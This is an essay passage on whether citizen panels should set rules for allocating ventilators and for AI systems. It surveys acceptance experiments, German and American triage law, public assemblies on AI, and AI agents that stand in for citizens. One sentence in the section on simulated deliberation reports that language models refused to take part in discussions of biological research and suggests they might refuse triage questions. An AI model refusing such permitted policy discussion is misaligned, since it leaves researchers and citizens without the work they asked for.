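| Publicity | The rule and the reasons for it are public | Usually the recommendations, less often the evidence |
| Relevance | Fair-minded people can accept the reasons as relevant to meeting needs with limited resources | A good test of this, but no guarantee |
| Appeal | People can challenge decisions, and the body can revise the rule | Nothing, once the panel has disbanded |
| Enforcement | Someone makes sure that the other three conditions are met | Nothing, since the panel has no power over hospitals |

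A mini-public helps most with keeping reasons relevant. When people have to explain to a varied group why income or church attendance should count, weak reasons are more likely to fail. Some still survive, and a few Marylanders continued to want prisoners to wait behind everybody else. Publicity depends on the organisers, and in most published health juries they did not release what the experts had told the jurors. Appeals and enforcement need a permanent institution.

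A transplant agency could meet all four conditions without holding a mini-public, so Daniels and Sabin's approach is a serious rival to the argument from representation. Its weakness is that someone must decide which reasons are relevant. If a committee of specialists decides, it may mistake its profession's habits for common sense. A mini-public could check the committee's reasons, and the agency could publish them, hear appeals and enforce the result.

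### Do people accept a panel's decisions?

A rule that put prisoners last might be popular without being legitimate. Acceptance still matters in practice, because staff and families have to live with the rule. Researchers usually measure acceptance by having people read about an invented decision that goes against them, since people who get the outcome they want tend to be satisfied with almost any procedure.

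Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, asked 1,309 Irish people whether they wanted a basic income, a regular payment to every adult. Each participant then read that the final decision had gone against their preference. The researchers varied whether parliament or a referendum decided, whether a citizens' assembly had advised beforehand, and whether the decision followed its advice. Participants rated, from 0 to 10, how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the result.

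| Change in the process | Effect on fairness | Effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly advised, and the decision followed its advice | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly advised, and the decision went against its advice | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| A referendum decided instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

An assembly increased acceptance even among study participants who opposed the outcome it recommended. The effect was modest, came mainly from people who distrusted politicians, and was smaller than the effect of letting everyone vote. A referendum on ventilator rules would therefore probably win more acceptance than a panel, although most voters would know much less about the subject than the panel's members.

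*Deliberative, Representative, or Both?* (Graham, 2026) compared assemblies with five other sources of advice in an experiment with 2,376 people and 42 policy issues. People saw a decision as more legitimate when an assembly had advised on it than when there was no advice, but advice from experts and written consultations raised perceived legitimacy more. It made no noticeable difference whether the description stressed that an assembly was representative or that it deliberated, the two qualities at the centre of Fishkin's case. Advice raised perceived legitimacy most among people who disliked the outcome, but it did not make them more willing to accept it. Acceptance did rise in the Irish experiment, but that experiment tested only one issue, so Graham's result is probably the better guide to policy in general.

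*Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) reports an experiment run in the United States, Ireland and Finland. People in all three countries found mini-publics moderately attractive but were very reluctant to let them make binding decisions. People who had served on one were more open to the idea. An earlier experiment with students, *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative*, also found that they preferred panels that only advise. In the three American states that Már and Gastil (2021) studied for *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, voters were either unsure about mini-publics or leaned towards distrusting them.

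Who sits on the panel also matters. In *Fair Enough?*, Paulis, Pilet and colleagues studied reactions to a climate assembly in Luxembourg and found that people's acceptance depended on whether they saw the members as like themselves and on their existing opinions.

The experiment closest to triage had the least encouraging result. *Public compliance with difficult political decisions in times of a pandemic* (Muradova and Suiter, 2022) reports an experiment from April 2020 in which 2,088 people in the United States and Britain read a news story about an extension of the COVID-19 lockdown. In some versions, a mini-public had discussed the decision first. Mentioning the mini-public did not make readers more willing to comply, and it could make those who distrusted mini-publics less willing. One possible reason is that stopping to consult a panel makes an emergency look less urgent. If so, a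 panel on who gets ventilators should finish its work long before a pandemic.

People who sit on a panel seem to accept defeat better. André Blais and three other political scientists studied an assembly that about 100 people joined in June 2023. Members who lost votes still embraced the result, according to the National Civic League's *Why Even the “Losers” Embraced the Outcome*. They had heard the other side and argued with it, which Ruth and her family would not have done. Nobody in these experiments lost more than an argument about policy, so they are weak evidence of how people react when a relative dies.

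### A reason for Ruth

Telling Ruth that 40 people voted for the rule would give her little reason to accept it. A good reason, if there is one, is whatever persuaded them to vote for it.

The usual reason is that, before anyone fell ill, the rule gave everyone the best chance of survival. Suppose a person does not know whether she will be in Ruth's position or Owen's, and each is equally likely.

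| Who gets the ventilator | Her chance of surviving | Life-years she can expect to gain |
|---|---|---|
| The patient more likely to recover (Owen) | 40% | 2.4 |
| The winner of a coin toss | 32.5% | 2.7 |
| The patient who would gain more life-years (Ruth) | 25% | 3.0 |

Someone who mainly wants to survive would choose the rule that favours Owen. Ruth could accept that as a reason for the rule, even though she loses the ventilator, because she might have chosen the same rule herself. But someone who wants as many years as possible would choose the rule that favours Ruth, so the argument doesn't show that she must accept the outcome. It is also less convincing for people who always knew which position they would be in, such as someone born with a condition that lowers her chance of surviving any serious illness.

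A panel can improve on this by answering the losing side in writing. If its report explained why members chose lives over life-years and how they answered those who disagreed, Ruth's family could see that someone had argued her case and could judge the reply. The hospital would also have to tell them which facts the decision was based on, here the estimates of 50% and 80%, and let them challenge a mistake while there was still time to correct it.

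None of this would help if the panel had put Ruth second because it thought old people mattered less. She could not be expected to accept that reason however many members had voted for it, and in many countries the law would forbid a hospital to act on it.

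## Which rules should no panel be allowed to adopt?

Suppose a panel hears a fair range of witnesses, deliberates for six days and votes 34 to 6 to put people who caused their own illness last in line for a ventilator. A second panel, just as well informed, votes to subtract points from the priority scores of patients with disabilities. Neither panel broke a procedural rule, so a hospital could justify refusing to apply their decisions only with a reason that overrides a fair vote.

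People would know about the blame rule's penalty in advance and could to some extent avoid it, which is a real argument for the rule. But a triage officer at two in the morning cannot find out whether Owen's pneumonia came from smoking, his job or bad luck, and Owen would die before anyone heard an appeal. Addiction also weakens the claim that smokers chose their illness. Canadian panels split over a similar penalty for unvaccinated patients. These objections make it a bad rule, but a body with the authority to make rules will sometimes make bad ones.

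Nobody can avoid the disability rule by behaving differently. A woman born with muscular dystrophy would go through life knowing that she ranked behind other people. The law in some countries already forbids such a rule.

### Germany's rulings on triage

During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine people complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had left triage to the recommendations of medical associations. They feared that doctors would treat their impairments as signs of a poor chance of survival. The court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* (2021) upheld the complaint of eight of them. The constitution forbids disadvantaging people because of disability, and the judges held that parliament had failed in its resulting duty to protect disabled patients in triage.

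The judges accepted that doctors may rank patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness, because that does not involve judging what anyone's life is worth. Ranking by long-term survival, however, would regularly put disabled people behind others, so a German panel probably could not adopt a rule based on life-years. Such a rule puts Ruth before Owen only because his progressive illness will shorten his life, and the court treats chronic illness as a disability if the impairment is serious and lasting. Using the 12-month survival estimates in the Quebec and Ontario protocols would also be legally doubtful in Germany.

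Some criteria can stand in for disability without mentioning it. The medical associations' recommendations referred to a frailty scale designed for other purposes. Many disabled people need help with daily tasks, so a doctor using the scale might rate them as frail even if they were likely to survive pneumonia. The Federal Constitutional Court did not object to scales as such, because they can speed up decisions and make them more consistent. But a panel that banned disability as a factor and then approved a frailty score could bring back much of what it had banned.

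Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises its terms. When an infectious disease had contributed to a shortage, doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, and could not count disability, age or frailty against anyone. Two doctors with intensive care experience had to examine the patients independently and agree. Nobody could take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Owen would have got the machine if he and Ruth had both been waiting, but Ruth would have kept it if staff had connected her at noon and he had arrived at two o'clock.

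Fourteen doctors, backed by the doctors' union Marburger Bund, challenged the law. In a decision dated 23 September 2025 and published on 4 November, the court declared section 5c void. The judges found that it restricted doctors' freedom to practise their occupation and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it, because this kind of regulation belongs to the states. They did not decide whether the criteria themselves were acceptable. Two of the eight judges dissented.

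The Bremen doctors' chamber (Ärztekammer Bremen) welcomed the decision in a press release, *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), roughly "doctors' freedom to choose treatment matters greatly". But the doctors won on a question of federal powers, and the 2021 ruling still stands. Lawmakers must still protect disabled people when intensive care runs short, as the Library of Congress points out. A critic on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, complained that the judges had blamed parliament for failing to act, then told it four years later that it was not the responsible legislature.

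Sixteen states now have to agree on common rules or write their own. The Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, was still pressing them to do so in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* of 22 April 2026.

The alliance wants more protection than the 2021 ruling requires. It accepts that doctors may ask whether a patient has a real chance of surviving intensive care, but it does not want them to compare the chances of patients who do. Ruth's 50% and Owen's 80% would count as equal. The alliance argues that such comparisons carry a particular risk of discrimination. Several expert bodies gave evidence that supports this, telling the court that doctors often misjudge disabled people's lives and prospects. However, the hospital would still have to choose between Ruth and Owen, and the alliance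 does not propose another way to do it. The obvious options are order of arrival and a lottery, but participants in the pandemic forums mostly disliked lotteries.

### Complaints against American triage plans

In March 2020 American disability groups complained to the Office for Civil Rights in the federal health department about a 2010 Alabama plan. The plan named severe intellectual disability among the conditions that could make someone a poor candidate for a ventilator. Federal law bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating against disabled people. About two weeks later, on 8 April, the office announced that the state had withdrawn the plan.

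Pennsylvania revised its guidelines the same month, removing criteria that gave people lower priority because of particular disabilities. Utah's revised plan, which the office announced that August, dropped long-term life expectancy as a criterion. American regulators and German judges thus made a similar distinction between surviving the present illness and living long afterwards.

These cases ended in agreements with a regulator rather than court judgments, so it is less clear how an American court would treat a rule that never mentions disability but still disadvantages some disabled people. The SOFA score, for example, depends partly on whether a patient can speak, so someone who lost her speech in an accident years ago may look sicker than she is. A panel could approve the score without noticing this, and a rule that uses the score would need an instruction to adjust for it.

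American disability law gives less protection against the blame rule, because having caused one's own illness is not a disability. But alcoholism can count as one, so a rule that put heavy drinkers last might be unlawful even though one that put reckless skiers last would not be.

### Rules for driverless cars

In 2017, a German ethics commission ruled out choosing between crash victims by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. Parliament turned part of this into law in 2021. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, an autonomous vehicle must put human life above other interests. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, its software may not weigh them by personal characteristics. A German panel therefore could not tell carmakers to spare the young, although most of the Moral Machine's visitors preferred that.

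The commission also said that nobody may offset victims against one another, but thought that programming cars to reduce the total number of injuries might be justifiable. These positions are easier to reconcile if the programming lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be in the road. The same defence can apply to a ventilator rule written before a pandemic.

Hospitals, however, cannot adopt the ban on personal characteristics in full. A car can treat every pedestrian alike, but a triage officer needs information about a patient's body to estimate her chance of survival. Under a complete ban, hospitals could choose between patients only by order of arrival or at random.

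### Who should filter the public's preferences?

Laws can be unjust, and a panel might be right to want one changed. A moral limit on panels therefore needs some basis besides current law.

The philosophers Julian Savulescu, Guy Kahane and Christopher Gyngell responded to the Moral Machine in *From public preferences to ethical policy* (2019). They treat public preferences as evidence, but argue that policymakers should first discard those that rest on prejudice or factual mistakes. Policymakers should then compare the remaining preferences with ethical theories, and they have the best reason to act where the two agree. Savulescu calls the method collective reflective equilibrium, after John Rawls's idea of adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together.

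The method easily removes a preference for saving people of high social status, which few ethicists would defend. It helps less with the blame rule, because some egalitarians think people should bear the consequences of their own choices, whereas a utilitarian would penalise smokers only if doing so saved more lives or discouraged smoking. The filter could even allow a rule on disability that German law forbids. Savulescu has argued that hospitals may consider life expectancy, which would count Owen's illness against him. Whoever chooses the theories that go into the filter therefore has a great deal of power over the rule.

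In a 2006 article on judicial review, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued against giving judges that kind of power. Citizens disagree about rights as sincerely as about taxes. If judges decide instead, a much smaller group has the same disagreement and also settles it by majority vote. The German judges' split over section 5c fits his description, and a committee of ethicists would probably split too.

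Waldron's argument gives little support to the disability rule, however, because he was defending elected legislatures in societies that generally take minority rights seriously. Most people have no vote on a panel chosen by lot, and a panel that ranks disabled people last gives some reason to doubt that its society takes minority rights seriously.

Ronald Dworkin described a narrower filter in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished what people want for their own lives from what they want other people to have. Someone who votes to put disabled patients last because she thinks less of them is doing more than protecting her own interests, and counting her vote lets her contempt affect who lives. Organisers could reject a rule on this ground without adopting a full theory of justice. But the test is too broad to use alone, because it would also exclude a childless man's vote to save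 children first.

A narrow limit seems easier to justify than a full theoretical filter. It would exclude any rule supported only by the belief that some patients' lives matter less, and would leave disputes between reasonable principles to the panel. The panel would have to publish its reasons, because it could adopt a rule such as "count life expectancy" either to save more years of life or out of a low opinion of disabled people. A rule adopted for respectable reasons could still be unlawful because of its effects.

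### Should the numbers count?

Requiring every panel to save the most lives would impose a principle that the philosopher John Taurek rejected in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). In his main example, six strangers will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and the other five need a fifth of it each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek would toss a coin to give each of the six an even chance of living.

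Taurek argued that each person stands to lose only one life, and that nobody suffers the five deaths added together. People rescuing objects from a fire sensibly save five rather than one, because the objects matter for their worth. But Taurek thought a rescuer should care about people because of what each of them would lose. He also thought that if the one person owned the drug they all needed, he could keep it without wronging the five, and he asked why an outsider should then be obliged to save the five instead.

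Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon, among others, have defended a reply to Taurek. A coin toss is fair when one stranger's life is at stake on each side. But if a second person is added to one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, the newcomer can complain that her presence made no difference to the decision. A follower of Taurek can answer that she got the same even chance as everybody else. Most people find the reply more convincing than the answer, but statistics can't settle the dispute because it is about what it means to treat people equally.

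Ruth and Owen add a complication because they would not benefit equally from the ventilator. A coin toss would give Ruth a 25% chance of surviving and Owen a 40% chance. To make their chances of survival equal, the lottery would have to give Ruth the machine with probability p, where

0.5p = 0.8(1 − p).

The answer is about 62%, and each patient would then have about a 31% chance of surviving. Suppose a hospital had 100 such pairs and one ventilator for each pair.

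| Rule | Expected survivors among 200 patients |
|---|---|
| Always choose the patient more likely to recover | 80 |
| Toss a coin | 65 |
| Use a lottery that gives both patients the same chance of surviving | About 62 |

Eighteen extra deaths are a lot to accept for the sake of equal chances, and a panel should see that figure before it votes. But a panel that still chose equal chances would be acting on a serious view about equality, without contempt for anyone, so forbidding that choice would be hard to justify. German constitutional law is closer to Taurek's view than many people might expect. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The 2021 triage ruling cites that judgment for the principle that human dignity forbids weighing life against life, but adds that lawmakers may still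 set criteria for allocating scarce treatment.

### Should a machine apply such a rule at all?

Some critics would object to automated triage even if the panel's rule were perfect. Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, told AI scientists on 30 October that certain decisions must never be delegated. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* quotes him in English as saying that decisions affecting human life must remain under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight". His examples were target lists and border databases, which risk reducing a person to a data point. He also worried that people harmed by a machine would have no one to hold responsible.

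Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully, but a court may later find, after considering the facts of that emergency, that he was not to blame. The 2017 driving commission doubted that engineers could turn such judgments into a general instruction, and concluded that nobody could program a choice between lives in a way that was beyond ethical dispute.

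Hospitals still rank patients when no one will write a rule, because a doctor with one ventilator and two patients has to choose between them. In evidence before the Federal Constitutional Court in 2021, the German intensive care association warned that hospitals would often allocate scarce treatment ad hoc, without clear criteria. The German Medical Association acknowledged that "subjective elements" could lead to discrimination, and other experts described unconscious stereotyping by staff under severe time pressure. Disabled patients would struggle to prove any of this, because an unwritten ranking leaves little for a court to examine.

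This reply supports written rules more than it supports machines, since doctors can follow a written rule too. Software adds speed and consistency and can keep a record of every ranking, but it also repeats its mistakes. The pope's demand for oversight is compatible with software that proposes a ranking, as long as a named person understands it, has time to question it and answers for the result. A single hospital officer who has to approve 200 rankings overnight can provide hardly any oversight.

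European law also relies on oversight. The EU AI Act treats AI systems for emergency patient triage as high-risk. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists the resulting duties, which include managing risks, checking data quality, keeping logs and providing for human oversight. Draft guidelines from the European Commission mention software that prioritises patients in an emergency department. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a triage tool that counts as a medical device would also have to comply with the medical device rules.

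These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment has moved the date to 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the amendment partly to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national supervision. Until the new date, patients depend mainly on older laws about discrimination, medical devices and data.

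Even then, the Act will not determine who comes first. Its requirements mostly concern how developers build and monitor a system, so a carefully documented program might meet many of them while putting smokers last. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. So a simple formula with weights set by a panel might not be covered, but a program that used machine learning to predict survival probably would be.

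### Three ways to enforce a limit

Organisers can exclude some options before the panel meets. This spares disabled members from listening to strangers debate whether their lives should count for less, and it leaves more time for open questions. But whoever writes the list can also remove options that are merely inconvenient. A list taken from existing discrimination law is safer, because elected lawmakers have approved it and voters can press them to change it. Exclusions still miss indirect effects, such as those of the frailty scale, so someone would need to simulate how the proposed rule would affect disabled patients before the panel's final vote.

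Courts can examine the finished rule, including its unexpected effects. In Germany, disabled people could bring their case without first showing that a hospital had refused to treat them. But the process was slow. The complaint dates from 2020, the court ruled in December 2021, and the law followed a year later. A court can also strike down a rule for reasons unrelated to its content and leave hospitals without a replacement. Germany has had no national triage law since the 2025 decision. The American regulator was much faster, so a panel's rule should probably go to a body of that kind first, and to the courts afterwards if needed.

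A veto would give the most power to the people with the most to fear from a rule, but somebody always loses in a tragic tradeoff. If older people, disabled people and parents of young children could each block a rule, perhaps no rule would pass, and hospitals would fall back on order of arrival or unwritten discretion. A veto for disability organisations alone could block any ranking by chance of survival, the criterion with the broadest support in the pandemic forums. Organisations may also disagree about what their members need.

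The Deutscher Behindertenrat wants at least as large a role as the medical associations in writing the rules, though it does not ask for a veto. It also wants advocates in hospitals to watch for stereotypes and forbidden criteria when staff apply the rules, and it wants staff to record the facts behind each decision. Lawmakers could also let a disability organisation delay a panel's rule once by sending it back with written objections, which the panel would have to answer before any hospital used the rule. If the organisation still thought the rule was unlawful, it could go to court before the next pandemic instead of during it.

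## What happened when mini-publics were asked about AI?

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in England considered whether the health service should use AI to match donated kidneys with patients if nobody could explain the matches. Their question was closer to the choice between Ruth and Owen than the questions put to the larger panels on AI that followed.

### Two British juries on accuracy and explanation

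The 18-member juries met for five days each in Manchester and Coventry. According to the Jefferson Center, the American non-profit whose staff facilitated them, they were commissioned by a patient safety research centre in Greater Manchester and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The two bodies asked the jurors whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that made the decisions less accurate.

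Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report that 451 people applied, and that most of those chosen had seen an advert on a job website. The organisers selected jurors who roughly matched the population of England, and also matched them to a national survey on comfort with full automation. The survey match was a sensible precaution, because a jury on AI could easily attract enthusiasts.

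Jurors compared three imaginary systems. System A was less accurate than a human expert, but anyone could trace its reasoning from start to finish. System B was as accurate as an expert and could show which facts mattered, but not how. System C was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation. All 36 jurors voted on which system to use in each of four cases.

| Case | System A: full explanation | System B: partial explanation | System C: most accurate |
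|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruiting staff | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. In the recruitment and criminal justice cases, they thought an explanation could help a rejected applicant improve or an offender change, and could expose bias in the data. They also doubted that any job had a single best candidate.

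One group of jurors compared getting a kidney to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won, "not which order the balls come up". But a patient who was passed over has more reason than the winner to want an explanation, since she may suspect a mistake. Some jurors saw this, and 13 of the 36 thought it at least fairly important for people to get an explanation in the kidney case. One wrote that patients would have no recourse if something went wrong, and also worried that the system would learn mostly from healthier patients and so widen inequalities.

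The contrast between medicine and other fields may partly reflect who gave evidence. The medical witnesses included a kidney patient waiting for a donor, while the witnesses on recruitment and criminal justice were professionals who might use the systems. The organisers also chose the accuracy levels to make the choice clear. In practice, a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, in which case there is no trade-off.

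The votes don't show that people would accept an unexplained rule for choosing between patients, because the juries' question did not separate that rule from the prediction it relies on. Even if no one knew how System C predicted Owen's 80% chance of recovery, a hospital could publish its reasons for deciding whether he should have priority over a patient with a 50% chance.

The two juries also provide a rare test of whether a second panel would agree with the first. Both heard the same presentations and had the same facilitators, and their votes were similar in three of the four cases. But on recruitment, 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B, while the Manchester jury split evenly, with six votes for each system. An official who saw only the Coventry result would have reported that the public clearly preferred System B.

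The ICO (2019) published a report on the research that June, with a plan for guidance. The juries were one of several sources, which also included industry representatives. In the resulting guidance, the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute tell organisations to be transparent and accountable, to consider their context and to think about how a decision affects people. The advice about context fits the juries' votes well, but a hospital can't tell from it which system to choose. The ICO was also cautious about the votes, because jurors had heard more about how accurate AI could be than about its limits and may have trusted it too readily.

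Other British juries gave human involvement more weight. Members of juries organised by the RSA, a charity, wanted a person to oversee AI in stop-and-search decisions and worried that medical AI would lack empathy.

### The American public assembly

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, ran the first national assembly on AI in the United States in October 2023 with the non-profit Center for New Democratic Processes. It was a research project, and no government commissioned it. Forty adults from 21 states met by video over eight days. Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview with Zhang from before the assembly met, describes the intended result as a public report on how the US government should approach AI risks.

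Eight experts gave evidence on AI systems built from search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data. Zhang (2024) reports in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that members held users responsible for misusing AI, but more of them blamed developers and deploying organisations when it caused harm. Most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who was accountable.

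Members also agreed that an AI system does serious harm if it violates people's rights, even when it is "technically correct". By that standard, a hospital could not defend a triage program just by showing that its survival predictions were accurate. The German constitutional court took a similar view of rankings by long-term survival. But the assembly did not have to decide which ventilator rules would violate its principle.

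The organisers presented the results in Washington that December, at an event hosted by the think tank Brookings. There is no sign that a federal agency changed a rule because of them. Zhang used the results to argue that agencies should hold their own assemblies.

### Stanford's forums with Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook, could have acted on a panel's advice without waiting for a legislature. It has held "community forums" with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which uses James Fishkin's method of deliberative polling. The October 2023 forum was about generative AI, and the next, in October 2024, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user as well as answering questions.

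*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses the lab, describes the 2024 forum. About 900 people from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey considered 19 proposals, with each country deliberating separately. Participants wanted to choose whether an agent remembered their past behaviour, rather than have it do so by default. They wanted agents to be open about the tasks they completed and to ask clarifying questions before answering. They were more willing to let an agent help with a personal relationship if the other person knew about it.

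About 1,000 other people answered the same surveys without deliberating. This control group makes the forum the best designed of the AI panels for measuring the effect of discussion. In several countries participants became much more positive about AI, and in Turkey the share who had used it rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants may simply have learned what AI was good for, but an AI company would also hope for this result. A control group cannot show whether different briefing materials would have made participants less positive about AI.

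CDDRL mentions no product that Meta changed as a result. The lab has since drawn politicians' attention to public attitudes toward AI at a December 2025 symposium that two members of Congress attended, according to the Hoover Institution, which co-hosted it.

In 2023, OpenAI made a more explicit promise to consider and respond to the views of 1,000 people on which AI risks mattered most, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report*. Like the project's later work on Collective Constitutional AI, this exercise gathered input from a large group of the public rather than convening a panel for days.

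### Snohomish County's assembly

The panel in Snohomish County, north of Seattle, had a more direct route to lawmakers. Journalists had revealed that city officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails and draft policy. The county council then passed a resolution supporting an assembly on how the county government should use AI. Civic Genius, a non-profit, sent 15,000 letters and drew a representative group from the people who replied. The group met over three weekends in May and June 2026.

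Accounts differ on how many people took part. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both give 40. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a reporter who attended, gives 29. The votes support the lower figure, because one proposal received 79%, which is possible with 29 voters (23 votes) but not with 40. Some of the original 40 may have dropped out.

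Proposals needed 80% support, and 35 of the more than 50 passed. Members wanted humans always to make the final decision, and staff to disclose when they used AI to answer emails. They also wanted legal recourse for residents whose data leaked, and an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. One proposal would have stopped the county from using AI to replace whole departments. It failed with 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

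Members came closest to life-and-death decisions when they discussed emergency calls. The county already uses a program called Cora to help its 911 operators decide what to ask. Members acted out a call in which an automated operator failed to recognize how serious a heart attack was. Some feared that AI would eventually replace the human operators, and one raised the risk of bias.

Participants also disagreed about how many mistakes to tolerate. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, while others preferred a limit closer to 5%. Neither limit determines who suffers from the errors. Suppose a program misjudges 50 of every 1,000 emergency calls, and 100 of those calls come from people who speak little English. If all 50 mistakes affected these callers, half of them would get the wrong response, but the program would still meet a 5% limit.

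The council received the final report on 8 July (Mehr Demokratie, *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*) and formally recognised the assembly's work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Councilmember Jared Mead had told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything but that he would be disappointed if it filed the proposals away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). By early December there was no sign that the council had adopted any of them.

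### Has a panel set a rule for unavoidable harm?

The organisers of these panels, the best known on AI, did not ask them to set a rule for how an AI system already in use should distribute unavoidable harm, and none did. A hospital or transplant agency may have held a panel on such a rule without much publicity.

The British jurors considered a case involving a scarce organ, but they voted on how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. More accurate matching doesn't determine whether a well-matched patient should come before a sicker one. The American assembly considered who should be held responsible after harm had happened, and Meta's participants considered how an agent should treat its own user.

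Snohomish's demand that a human make the final decision only moves the choice to someone else. If the county had one ambulance and two callers, a human dispatcher would still need to know which caller should come first. The Canadian and London panels did face that kind of question, but for rules that doctors would apply. Nobody has yet asked citizens both to choose who loses and to check that a working AI system follows their choice.

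### Simulated citizens

A panel that took on both tasks would need months of preparation and could examine only a few versions of a rule. Some researchers therefore want to use language models to simulate citizens.

The modest version of this idea uses AI to add missing perspectives to a human panel. *The Empty Chair* (2025) tested a tool for this at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university should cut its carbon emissions. The organisers had not chosen the students by lottery, so the group was skewed, which made it a useful test. A triage panel could use such a tool to raise the perspectives of patients with rare conditions, since a random panel of 40 will often include none. But the arguments a model generates on behalf of a disabled patient might be stereotypes, and organisers can usually invite a disabled patient instead.

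A more ambitious version sends an AI agent in each citizen's place. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each agent first interviews the citizen it represents about the topic, then joins a written discussion with the other agents, sending one message per round under an alias. Another agent drafts a policy and revises it after each round.

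The team began by having agents simulate people in 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible point because the agents already agreed. Simulated people may therefore be a poor guide to triage, where real panels stayed divided over pregnancy and vaccination after hours of talk. To force some disagreement, the researchers had agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. On privacy, for example, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data and personal ownership of data.

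The researchers measured each person's influence by how close the final budget came to the one that person wanted. If the person wanted shares p₁ to p₄ and the group chose g₁ to g₄, all in percent, the similarity is

100 − ½ (|p₁ − g₁| + |p₂ − g₂| + |p₃ − g₃| + |p₄ − g₄|).

Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 but got 25 each would score 100 − ½ (15 + 5 + 5 + 15), or 80.

In 5,947 simulated discussions, people had more influence if they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, or if they were built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rather than on models from four other companies. Two citizens with the same views could therefore get unequal results because of how they instructed their agents or which company's model the agents used. Loud people dominate human meetings too, but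 a facilitator can notice and step in. Another 53 discussions failed because models refused to discuss biological research, and a model might also refuse to discuss who should go without a ventilator.

### How closely did the agents match real people?

The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, using quotas to match the population. Each person tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order, and rated each one from 1 to 10.

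| Process | What the person did | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | Gave an interview, then an agent debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview, then one AI wrote the budget | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The 68% matches their results on a standard satisfaction questionnaire, where being represented by an agent scored 0.26 standard deviations above the single AI and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. The same calculation gives lower figures for their other two measures of satisfaction, about 58% when people compared the three processes directly and 40% for the ratings they gave along the way.

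None of these figures measures whether the agents made the decision people would have made themselves. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one felt that theirs "was steamrolled". The study also did not compare agents with a mini-public, because its "direct discussion" placed one human among four machines. Participants were evenly split when asked to compare agents with a discussion among real people.

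An agent is also based only on what a person said before the discussion. In the study, people's own budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points after they took part directly. A mini-public is meant to find out what people think after such a shift, so an agent could represent a person's first opinion accurately and still miss the one they would have reached through discussion.

Researchers could test this by interviewing the members of a real jury before it met, letting their agents deliberate on the same evidence, and comparing the two sets of votes. The simulation would do well if it matched the jury as closely as a second human jury would, since even the Manchester and Coventry juries voted differently on recruitment. Even so, Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify what people contribute, not to replace them.

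### Predicting a judgment and making one

Language models are improving quickly, and if one passed that test, Fishkin's argument would seem to support using it in place of a panel. If a panel has authority because it shows what the public would think after reflection, a reliable simulation shows the same thing for less money and can be run a thousand times to average out the effects of chance.

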